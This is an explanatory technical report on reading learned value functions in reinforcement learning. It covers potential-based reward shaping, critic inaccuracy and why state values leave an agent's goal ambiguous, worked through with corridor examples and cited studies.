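# Reading Learned Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning: Which States Does an Agent Treat as Worth Approaching?

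## What is a learned value potential, and where does an agent keep one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current situation, then receives a number, the reward, and a new situation. The agent tries different actions without being shown the right one, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models this way.

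Besides learning how to act, many reinforcement learning agents learn a function that takes in a situation and outputs an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. Training pushes the agent towards situations with higher estimates, so inspecting them is an obvious way to investigate what the agent is pursuing. If the estimates are high where the designers would want them low, somebody might notice before the agent is deployed. How much an inspection can reveal depends on what the numbers represent.

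### States, returns and values

A state is the agent's situation as defined in the learning problem, such as the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard, the last few frames of a video game, or the text written so far. A policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions, and formally it maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, a rule for which state follows which, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

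The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward shrinks for each step of delay. The return is the sum of discounted rewards from a given moment on:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

For example, an agent might step left or right along a corridor of five states, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A step left from state 1 leaves it where it is. Entering state 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). No other step earns a reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always steps right gets a return of 1 from state 4, 0.9 from state 3, 0.81 from state 2 and 0.729 from state 1.

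Those four numbers are values. The value function, V(s), gives the return expected from state s if the agent keeps following its current policy. State 5 has the value 0, even though reaching it is the goal, because the episode ends there and no further reward follows. Values depend on the policy as well as the corridor. For an agent that steps left or right at random, state 3 is worth only about 0.47. V* denotes the values under the best possible policy, which in this corridor is to walk right.

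The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s. If the agent walks right afterwards, stepping right in state 3 has a Q-value of 0.9, and stepping left has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. An agent that knows its Q-values can act by choosing the action with the largest Q-value. Under the best policy, V(s) is the largest Q-value in s.

Agents do not get these numbers handed to them. They start from guesses and correct the guesses after each step, using the temporal-difference (TD) error:

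δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent left and s' is the one it reached. The error measures how much better or worse the step went than the agent's estimates predicted. Suppose the estimate for state 4 is already correct at 1, while the estimate for state 3 is 0.5. A step right from state 3 gives δ = 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for state 3 rises to 0.54. Learning from the next state's estimate instead of waiting for the end of the episode is called bootstrapping. A table holds the estimates in small problems, while in large ones a neural network computes them and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared TD error.

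### Potentials

The word "potential" comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra reward along the way to a goal. Designers do this because when reward is rare, as in a long corridor, an agent can wander for a long time before it learns anything. The added reward can also teach the wrong behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly and never try to win. In a real case, reported in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to Klassen's course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

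Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot do this. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and add to the reward for moving from s to s' the amount

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Gains in potential earn something and losses cost something. The proof that this is harmless needs only a sum. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted extra rewards add up to

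[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After N steps only the two ends are left:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first of these terms goes to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every return from that start by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same and the best policy is still the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that single steps around a loop may still give a positive bonus. The guarantee is only that no policy can raise its total bonus by looping.

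Conversely, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Tasks that end need one more condition. The agent's actions determine which state is final and when the agent reaches it, so they affect the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N). *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows the problem with two goals. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000; the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first earns 1000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent learns to prefer the goal with no reward. The problem can also occur with a single goal. If state 5 in the corridor has a potential of −2, arriving after N steps contributes 0.9ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 − 1.8), which is negative,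 so the agent does better by never arriving.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends. Grześ stresses that this also applies to episodes the designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps, which can end in almost any state. The same state can keep its ordinary potential when it occurs in the middle of another episode.

### The corridor, shaped by its own values

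So far, Φ is unrestricted. If we use the corridor's value function as the potential, the total reward for each step, original plus shaping, is as follows.

| State | V(s), used as Φ(s) | Total reward for a step right | Total reward for a step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.0729 (stays in place) |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.1539 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 0 | episode over | episode over |

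The step left from state 3, for instance, gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The last step right, from state 4 into state 5, earns the original reward of 1 but loses the full potential of state 4, so the total is again 0. Because every wrong step now gives an immediate negative reward and every correct step gives 0, the agent no longer has to find a distant reward and work backwards from it.

The telescoping result holds here too. An agent that starts in state 3, takes one step left and then walks right reaches the goal on its fourth step, for an original return of 0.9³ = 0.729. Its shaped return is −0.171, which is lower by 0.9, the potential of state 3. Shaping also lowers the return by 0.9 for an agent that walks straight from state 3 to the goal, from 0.9 to 0.

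The entries in the two right-hand columns are also related to the TD error. With Φ = V, the shaped reward is r + γV(s') − V(s), which is the TD error. A value function and a potential are therefore similar. Each assigns a number to every state, and the learner can use the change in that number from one state to the next to judge whether a step was good. Klassen notes that using V* as the potential gives every state a shaped value of zero, which makes learning easy, so a designer might do well to approximate V*. Ng, Harada and Russell did this by hand in a grid world where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went as intended with probability 0.8. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is a rough estimate of the remaining reward.

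Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, when values are stored in a table, an agent with a shaping potential learns the same way as an unshaped agent whose value table starts out equal to that potential. Bahrpeyma notes that the two tables always differ by Φ(s), so shaping shifts the values an inspector would read. The agents also behave alike only if adding a constant to all the action values in a state does not change their choices.

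This report uses "value potential" to mean any learned function that scores states by how much they are worth approaching, whether it is a critic, a Q-function or a shaping potential. The term is not established in the field. It excludes the potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's grid world, which they wrote by hand.

### Where an agent keeps one

Textbooks classify agents partly by how they use a learned value function. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has separate parts on value-based agents, policy-gradient and actor-critic agents, and planners such as MuZero. The classification matters to anyone inspecting an agent because it shows whether the agent uses its learned values to choose actions or used them only in training.

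A value-based agent chooses actions directly from its Q-function and has no separate policy. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen, runs the current frames through a network that outputs one Q-value per possible action. It takes the action with the largest Q-value, apart from a small share of random moves for exploration. Changing the Q-values therefore changes the agent's behaviour when a different action ends up with the largest value.

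An actor-critic agent has two networks, or one network with two outputs. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value function. In the common versions of the method, the critic is used only to train the actor. Training makes an action more likely in a state if it leads to a positive TD error, and less likely if the error is negative. In some versions for continuous actions, such as TD3, the critic estimates Q-values instead, and training moves the actor towards actions with high estimated Q-values. In both cases, the critic doesn't choose actions, so deleting it after training doesn't change how the agent acts. The actor's choices can therefore disagree with the critic's estimates.

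A potential learned for shaping also works only through training. It is added to the reward that trains the agent and has no further use once training stops. Designers have obtained such potentials in many ways. Grześ and Kudenko, in 2010 work that Bahrpeyma reviews, had an agent learn values over a coarse version of the state space and used them as a potential over the full one. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) describes a value function learned from observation alone and offers two uses for it. The agent can maximise the learned values directly, but then it may get stuck wherever they are wrong. The gentler option is to reward the difference γV(s') − V(s). If that difference were the whole reward, though, the sum would telescope and only the potential of the final state would distinguish one policy from another.

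Search-based game players combine the two roles. DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero look ahead through possible continuations before each move. A value estimate scores the positions at the edge of the search, the search carries those scores back to the moves available now, and the program plays the move the search favours. The value estimate therefore affects every choice directly, but a policy network also guides which moves the search explores, and the search can overturn either network's initial output. The search results also serve as training data for the policy.

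A language model trained without a critic has no ready-made value function to inspect. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and an action is the next word or fragment of a word. Some methods train a critic, which predicts from an unfinished answer what score the finished one will get. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Direct Preference Optimization trains on pairs of better and worse answers, without a critic or a separate reward model. Where a reward model does exist, it scores complete responses rather than predicting the future reward expected from an incomplete one.

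### When the potential comes from the agent's own estimates

V* would be an ideal potential, but an agent that had V* would have nothing left to learn. The natural substitute is the agent's current value estimate. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) sets the potential to η times this estimate, where the designer picks η.

This creates a feedback loop in which the estimate sets the potential, the potential enters the reward, and the reward trains the estimate. In the corridor, all estimates begin at zero, and so does the shaping reward. The first arrival at state 5 raises the estimate for state 4. A step from state 3 to state 4 then earns extra reward, although the environment itself gives none, and the estimate for state 3 rises faster than it would with ordinary bootstrapping. Errors spread in the same way. If the estimate for state 2 is too high by accident,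 steps into state 2 earn extra reward, and the neighbouring estimates rise too.

Whether the loop settles down is a matter of arithmetic. Putting the potential into the learning rule gives this target for the estimate:

r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s')

The update now counts the next state's value 1 + η times and subtracts η times the state's own value. Adamczyk and colleagues show that one round of updates can multiply the largest error by at most |η| + γ|1 + η|. If that factor is below 1, the errors shrink and the estimates converge. For positive η, this means η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or about 0.053 in the corridor. Below this limit, the estimates settle at the original values divided by 1 + η and the potential at η/(1 + η) times the original values, which changes the numbers but keeps the states in the same order.

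The loop adds no new information for the simplest learner, which updates V by the TD error. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that this learner makes the same updates as an unshaped learner with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η and the reward divided by the same factor. Learning Q-values adds a further term.

Their experiments went far beyond the proven range. On 40 Atari games they used γ = 0.99, for which the limit on η is about 0.005, and tried η values from 0.5 to 10. Training did not collapse, and the median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of the human level. Results were best at η of about 2 and worse above it. Of the 40 games, 21 improved by more than 10% and 6 got worse, but those counts use the best of six settings for each game, with five runs per setting, so some of the apparent gain must come from choosing the setting after seeing the results. The aggregate curve is better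 evidence, and it shows that the loop can help in practice at settings where no one has proved that it converges.

A changing potential raises a second difficulty, because the sum telescopes only if each state's potential cancels against itself. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent arrives in state 3 when that state's potential is 0.5, but the potential rises to 0.9 before the agent leaves. Arriving adds 0.9 × 0.5 to the return, and leaving subtracts 0.9 × 0.9 in the same discounted terms, so 0.36 is lost. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if leaving a state subtracts the potential it had when the agent arrived, even if the estimate has changed since. In the example, leaving then subtracts 0.9 × 0.5, the same amount that arriving added.

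Agents that learn from stored experience, such as DQN, instead return to old steps and recompute the shaping from the latest potential. In Bahrpeyma's analysis, each version of the potential is legitimate on its own, but the learner faces a changing sequence of shaped problems. He also warns against claiming that shaping preserves the original task's best policy just because the potential has the right form, when that potential depends on the learner's own changing parameters.

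In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) trained a second value function alongside the first and used it as a changing potential over states and actions. This was meant to let a designer add any bonus without changing the best policy. On a 20 × 20 grid with a bonus for moving right or down, an agent that received the bonus directly learned to loop for the bonus instead of heading to the goal, while an agent using their method learned faster than one without advice. Five years later, Behboudian and colleagues showed, by proof and by experiment, that the method can change the best policy. According to Bahrpeyma, the correction that restores the guarantee also removed much of the benefit in their tests.

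Stability is also poorly understood. DQN keeps two copies of its network, a current one and one that lags behind to give steadier targets. Bahrpeyma suggests taking the potential from the lagging copy as a precaution, but offers no proof that this helps. Adamczyk and colleagues also expected the lagging copy to work better, but found that the current network, whose estimates change faster, performed drastically better.

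## Why is a learned value function hard to read?

The value function of the five-state corridor is easy to read because it consists of five numbers. Most agents of interest work from images or text, and how easily we can read their value functions depends first on how the agents store them.

### Tables, weighted sums and neural networks

A table has one entry per state. An inspector can find the value of state 3 by reading its entry, 0.9, without checking any others. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes tables as practical for problems with around a million states.

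A weighted sum needs far fewer numbers. The designer chooses features, which are named properties of a state, and training finds a weight for each. In the corridor, one feature is almost enough. If d is the number of steps to the goal, the formula 1.09 − 0.09d gives 1, 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73 for states 4 to 1, against true values of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The weight means that each extra step lowers the value by about 0.09. Weights are harder to trust when two features usually occur together, since training can divide the credit between them in many ways. A plain sum also can't represent that an enemy is dangerous only to an agent without a shield, unless the designer adds a feature for that combination.

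A neural network builds its own features. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function (such as replacing negative results with zero) and passes the result on. A weight in the middle of the network therefore multiplies a quantity that has no name, and its effect on the final value depends on all the later layers. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Even the small value networks that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) studied in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, with two hidden layers of 64 units, have 4,096 weights between those layers. The Minecraft agent VPT, which Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined in *Interpretability in Action*, has 250 million parameters. They write that tables and linear functions often represent values clearly, but almost all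 state-of-the-art reinforcement learning uses deep networks.

A table can't list a value for every possible image because there are too many. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible settings. There are therefore 256¹²²⁸⁸ possible images, or about 10²⁹⁵⁹², compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Most of those images are noise that no game would show, so a fairer count might take a game with ten different objects, each in any of 64 squares. This still gives 64¹⁰ states, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. At four bytes per value, the table would fill 4.6 million terabytes. Plotting every state is also impractical, since a program that plotted a million states per second would need about 36,500 years. A network avoids the table by computing the value of any image on demand from the same set of weights, but this leaves no list of values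 to inspect.

### Sources of opacity

Even a correct value can be hard to interpret because it combines danger, distance and the size of the reward in one number. It also reflects progress, because work already done shortens what remains. With γ = 0.9, an agent seven steps from a certain reward of 1 is in a state worth 0.9⁶, or 0.53. A state one step from the same reward, with a 47% chance of falling into a pit on the way, is also worth 0.53. So is a state one step from a certain reward of 0.53. Values can be easier to interpret in language-model training. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set γ to 1 and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The true value of a half-written answer is then the probability that the model will get it right, although the number still doesn't show what makes success likely.

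Inside the network, units and concepts don't match one to one. A network can spread a concept over many units, an idea that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces to 1986 work by Hinton and others. A single unit can also respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Suppose one unit is active for coins and walls, and another for coins and enemies. A coin activates both, but so does a wall next to an enemy. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to undo this mixing.

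The network's features may not match human categories either. When Jucys and colleagues placed a motionless villager in brown clothes under some leaves, VPT treated it as a tree and punched it to death in roughly 30% of episodes. They also note that interpretability techniques from computer vision often fail on reinforcement learning agents that work from images, though training on varied levels can make an agent's features easier to interpret.

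Training also introduces errors. Bootstrapping computes targets from the value function's own estimates, so the targets shift with every update, unlike the fixed labels used to train an image classifier. An error in one state's value then spreads to the states that lead to it.

Q-learning, the method behind DQN, has a further bias because its target uses the largest estimated Q-value in the next state. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Thrun and Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that this inflates the target even when the errors average zero. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The larger estimate is 0.6 in three cases out of four and 0.4 in the fourth, so it averages 0.55. With ten such actions, the average is almost 0.6. The survey also reports a 2018 finding by van Hasselt and colleagues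 that value estimates temporarily jumped by more than 10% in most DQN runs across 57 Atari games. The values someone reads can therefore depend on the stage of training.

Learned values can also be too low. Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by using two sets of estimates with largely independent errors. In tests with many actions, *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) found that Double Q-learning underestimated values, while several other methods overestimated them. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found that shrinking the actor network also made the critic underestimate values. Someone reading a value function therefore can't correct for bias by lowering every value.

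Finally, an agent learns only from states it has visited, and its values for other states are extrapolations. If an agent in the corridor always starts in state 3 and walks right, it never visits states 1 and 2. The formula 1.1 − 0.1d, where d is the number of steps to the goal, exactly fits the values of the two states it does visit and is close to the true values in states 1 and 2. But for a state 20 steps from the goal in a longer corridor, the formula gives −0.9, although the true value is about 0.14 and no reward in the corridor is negative.

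The problem is worse in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the learned policy selects actions that the recordings don't cover. The network has to extrapolate their values, TD updates spread the resulting overestimates to other states and actions, and the agent collects no new experience to correct them. This matters for safety inspections because the dangerous states of most concern are often ones the agent rarely visited.

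### How well do critics fit the true values?

Ilyas and colleagues trained agents to control simulated walking bodies with two common actor-critic methods, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). On held-out data, the critics' predictions were close to the targets used in training but were off by about 50% from the true values. On the training data, both errors were small. The critics still helped, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that its critic's value estimates are accurate. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, report that value networks get stuck in local optima and fit actual returns poorly.

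Larger networks haven't solved the problem. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used PPO to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the model finish it 256 times and counted how often the answer was correct. The critic looked well trained by its explained variance, a standard measure for which 1 is a perfect score, which was between 0.7 and 0.9. Yet the share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and only reached 65%. Part of the shortfall is measurement noise, as even a perfect critic would miss that band about one time in nine when the chance of success is 50%. Noise is a weaker explanation for the results of a second test, in which the critic was given five possible next steps and picked the best one at close to the rate of random guessing for most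 of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions, which Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect is because later steps are more varied and less like the training data.

A critic can score well overall and still fail to rank the next steps. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared critic predictions with the results of 128 to 256 continuations from each of many points in a model's answers. The critic distinguished answers likely to succeed from answers likely to fail, but its prediction stayed nearly flat within an answer, even though the true chance of success often jumped from one point to the next.

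They trace this partly to the training target, which is the final score R at every point in an answer. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of the predictions

where vₜ is the prediction at point t and v̄ is the average prediction. Suppose the true chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.8 during an answer that turns out to be correct. Predicting 0.2 and then 0.8 gives an error of 0.34, while predicting 0.5 both times gives only 0.25. With enough answers through each point, the true values would still have the lowest error, but training has only a limited sample. Neighbouring points also share nearly all their text, so training pushes their predictions in similar directions.

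The same flattening occurred in FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. As Li and colleagues enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's map of values became smoother and less accurate. For language models, training the critic on only a few well-spaced points per answer reduced its squared error by 11% to 36%, depending on the position in the answer. The training method therefore accounts for at least some of the problem.

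Wang and colleagues tested whether a PPO critic could at least predict if the chance of success would rise or fall between two points. It was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance. In one answer, the model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 and then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Many steps barely change the chance of success, which makes it hard to measure whether it rose or fell. But in a separate comparison that kept only changes larger than the sampling noise, standard critics were still right only 51% of the time, and the redesigned critic that Wang and colleagues propose was right 54% of the time. This study and the one by Li and colleagues share several authors and use the same family of models, so their results are not fully independent.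 The VinePPO experiments came from a different group and used different models.

Some critics fail outright. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, ran 612 training runs where a critic learned Q-values for simulated bodies, and stopped any run in which the critic's error or its Q-values exploded. With four updates per step of experience, they stopped 31 of 64 runs on a two-legged walker and 11 of 32 on a four-legged body. By then the Q-values were on the order of 100,000. This was a deliberate stress test, with very wide networks and no normalisation. Networks of standard size stayed stable in a shorter test, and adding a normalisation layer prevented every such failure on the walker but lowered the return.

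A critic may also lose plasticity, the ability to fit new data. Its values may then lag behind the changing policy and describe an earlier version of the agent. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments* (2026) treats exploding Q-values as one possible cause. Researchers often use the share of dormant units, which are inactive for nearly all inputs, as a warning sign. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that this share rises late in training in large, densely connected critics. But it is a poor guide to whether the values are sound. Bu and colleagues found that some critics kept learning with more than three quarters of their units dormant, and that the dormant share predicted which runs would explode no better than chance.

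### Errors, priorities and ambiguity

A value read from a critic may therefore reflect an error rather than a priority. Suppose a warehouse robot's critic gives a high value to a spot beside a fragile shelf. Training may have rewarded the robot for going there, or the value may be wrong because the robot hardly ever visited the spot or because an overestimate spread from a neighbouring state. Conversely, if a critic gives almost the same value before and after a disastrous step, an inspector might wrongly conclude that training made the agent indifferent to the disaster.

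The direct way to check a state's predicted value is to let the agent continue from that state many times and average the returns. This is easy with text, because a program can feed the same partial answer back to the model, but it is often impractical with a physical robot.

Learned values that predict reward poorly can still affect what the agent does. DQN chooses actions by their Q-values even when those values are wrong, and *Reinforcement Learning* warns that a critic's overestimates can lead the actor towards unsafe or unrealistic actions.

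More accurate critics and better tools would make value functions easier to read, but a readable function can still leave the agent's goal ambiguous. The corridor's table is complete and exact, yet it gives state 4 a value of 1 and state 5, where the reward is, a value of 0. Someone who saw only the table could read every entry correctly and still conclude that the agent was trying to reach state 4 and avoid state 5.

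## What do the numbers say about the agent's goal?

The corridor table was misleading because a value combines reward with nearness to reward. Even if we account for this, the values are still ambiguous because agents with completely different value functions can behave identically.

### One behaviour, many value maps

Potential-based shaping changes every return from a state s by −Φ(s), so it turns V(s) into V(s) − Φ(s) and Q(s,a) into Q(s,a) − Φ(s). The shift in Q is the same for every action because the path starts in s whichever action the agent takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that both results hold for every policy, not just the best one. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. It stays the same because Φ(s)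 cancels.

An agent can still prefer one direction over another when its value map is flat. For the corridor agent shaped with Φ = V, the value of every state is V(s) − V(s) = 0, yet the agent still walks right. In state 3, the Q-value is 0 for stepping right and −0.171 for stepping left.

Shaping can even reverse the map, as with this potential:

| State | Φ(s) | Value after shaping | Total reward for a step right |
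|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.271 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.9 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.271 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

This agent also walks right, from the state with the highest value to the one with the lowest. The rewards it collects on the way make up for the falling values.

When an agent's reward includes a bonus for acting randomly, the same policy is compatible with any set of state values. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the reward that produces each combination. For a given policy and any choice of numbers for the states, exactly one reward function (up to how it averages over random outcomes) makes that policy optimal and those numbers its state values. For example, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that using the logarithm of each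 action's probability as the reward gives every state a value of zero without changing the policy.

### Differences and constants

An agent chooses an action by comparing r + γV(s') across the states it can reach in one step. Adding the same number to the values of all those states doesn't change which action it chooses. The agent never chooses between states 1 and 4 of the corridor, so no single choice depends on which has the higher value. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes the same limit for scores learned from demonstrations. The scores rank the actions within a state exactly, but each state has its own unknown offset, so scores from different states aren't comparable.

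Adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose the designer adds 0.2 to the reward for every step in the corridor. From state 4, finishing now earns 1.2, but walking back and forth forever earns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the best policy never finishes. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that constant shifts in reward are harmless only when episode length is fixed or controlled.

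Adding a constant to the potential is safer because it doesn't change the best policy, as long as the potential stays at zero in the final state. However, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the constant can determine whether an agent learns that policy in a reasonable time.

The reason is the initial Q-values. If they all equal Q₀, the first update raises an action's Q-value only if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. If a good action's reward is below this threshold, its Q-value drops and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried, while a bad action whose reward is above the threshold gets repeated. Shifting the potential by b/(γ − 1) adds b to the reward for every step except the last, so a designer can choose b to put the rewards for good actions above the threshold and those for bad actions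 below it.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a square grid with γ = 0.95, a potential based on distance to the goal, and starting Q-values of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent did not find the best policy within 250,000 steps unless b had the value that matched its starting Q-values. For starting Q-values of 1, that value lowered the potential by 1 in every non-final state. When every step gave a reward of −1, even the matching shift failed in some of the five runs. In those runs, the agent kept returning to a state where the step limit had once ended an episode.

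The constant b also mattered for DQN agents. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, only b = 0 and b = 1 reliably produced a policy that solved the task. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, performance was close to zero whenever b was positive. Two agents given the same task can therefore have value maps that differ by a constant because of how their designers helped them learn.

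### Working back from values to rewards

A state can have a high value because it gives a reward or because it leads to one. State 4 in the corridor is instrumental in this sense, as is holding a key that opens a treasure chest. When the inspector knows which state comes next, the two cases can be separated. Without randomness, V(s) = r + γV(s'), so the reward that the values imply is

r = V(s) − γV(s').

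In the corridor, the step from state 3 to state 4 has an implied reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and the steps from states 1 and 2 also give 0. The step from state 4 to state 5 gives 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1. The table therefore implies a single reward, for entering state 5, although it seemed to show an agent heading for state 4 and avoiding state 5.

This formula works only for the actions the policy takes. For a step left from state 3, it gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.171, although that step earns nothing. The general version is r = Q(s,a) − γV(s'), which gives 0.729 − 0.729 = 0. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses the general version to produce training targets for a reward network, and limits extreme results to keep training stable.

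Both versions of the calculation recover the total reward used in training, including any shaping. For the agent with the blank map, the values alone imply a reward of 0 for every step right, including the last, so they don't reveal the goal. Its Q-values do show the penalties for stepping left, but those are the rewards after shaping.

An inaccurate critic also distorts the implied reward. If e(s) is the critic's error in state s, the implied reward for moving from s to the next state s' is off by e(s) − γe(s'). With γ = 0.9, errors of 0.2 in both states mostly cancel, leaving an error of 0.02. Errors of +0.05 in s and −0.05 in s' leave a larger error of 0.095. Small errors that vary from state to state can therefore distort the implied reward more than a large error that all states share.

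The inspector also needs to know the next state, which has to come from a simulator or a recording of the agent's steps because a value network can't supply it. If transitions are random, the formula can give the wrong reward for a single step. Suppose an action earns nothing and leads with equal chance to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The original state is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the agent reaches the state worth 1, the formula gives 0.45 − 0.9 = −0.45, and if it reaches the state worth 0, the formula gives +0.45. To get the correct answer, 0, the inspector has to average over many repetitions of the same action in the same state.

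With language models, the next state is easy to work out because it is the existing text plus the chosen token (a word or part of a word). The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that treats a model's logits, its raw scores for the possible next tokens, as Q-values. Working backwards from these Q-values gives an implied reward for every token. The proof assumes that the training text came from near-optimal writers.

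However, adding the same amount to every logit at one point in the text doesn't change any token's probability. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore notes that a model's logits only need to get the advantages right, and the values they imply can be arbitrarily inaccurate. If all the logits after a certain phrase rise by 5, the implied reward rises by 5 for each token that could come next and falls by 5γ for the token that completes the phrase. The model still writes the same text, so this is another case of the shaping ambiguity.

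### Learning the reward and the potential separately

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually an expert's demonstrations. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "inherently ill-posed" because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tried to solve the shaping part of the problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by learning the reward and the potential as separate functions.

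Their method, AIRL, trains an agent alongside a classifier that tries to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. The classifier gives each step a score

f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is meant to capture the reward and h the potential. It then estimates the probability that the step came from the expert as eᶠ / (eᶠ + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the agent's probability of choosing that action. The agent earns more reward for steps that look like the expert's. Training alternates between the two, so the classifier gets better at detecting differences and the agent gets better at removing them.

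When the agent matches the expert perfectly, the best classifier outputs ½ for every step. Then eᶠ = π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's probability of choosing the action. The method assumes that the expert acts somewhat randomly but favours better actions, with the logarithm of each action's probability equal to its advantage. If transitions aren't random and the reward depends only on the current state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). This has the same form as f, which suggests that g is the reward and h is the value function, each up to a constant. An inspector could apply the method to a trained agent by treating that agent as the expert.

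The proof requires that transitions are not random, that the classifier reaches its optimum, and that both the true reward and g depend only on the current state. The corridor's reward does not meet the last condition, because in state 4 only the step right earns anything.

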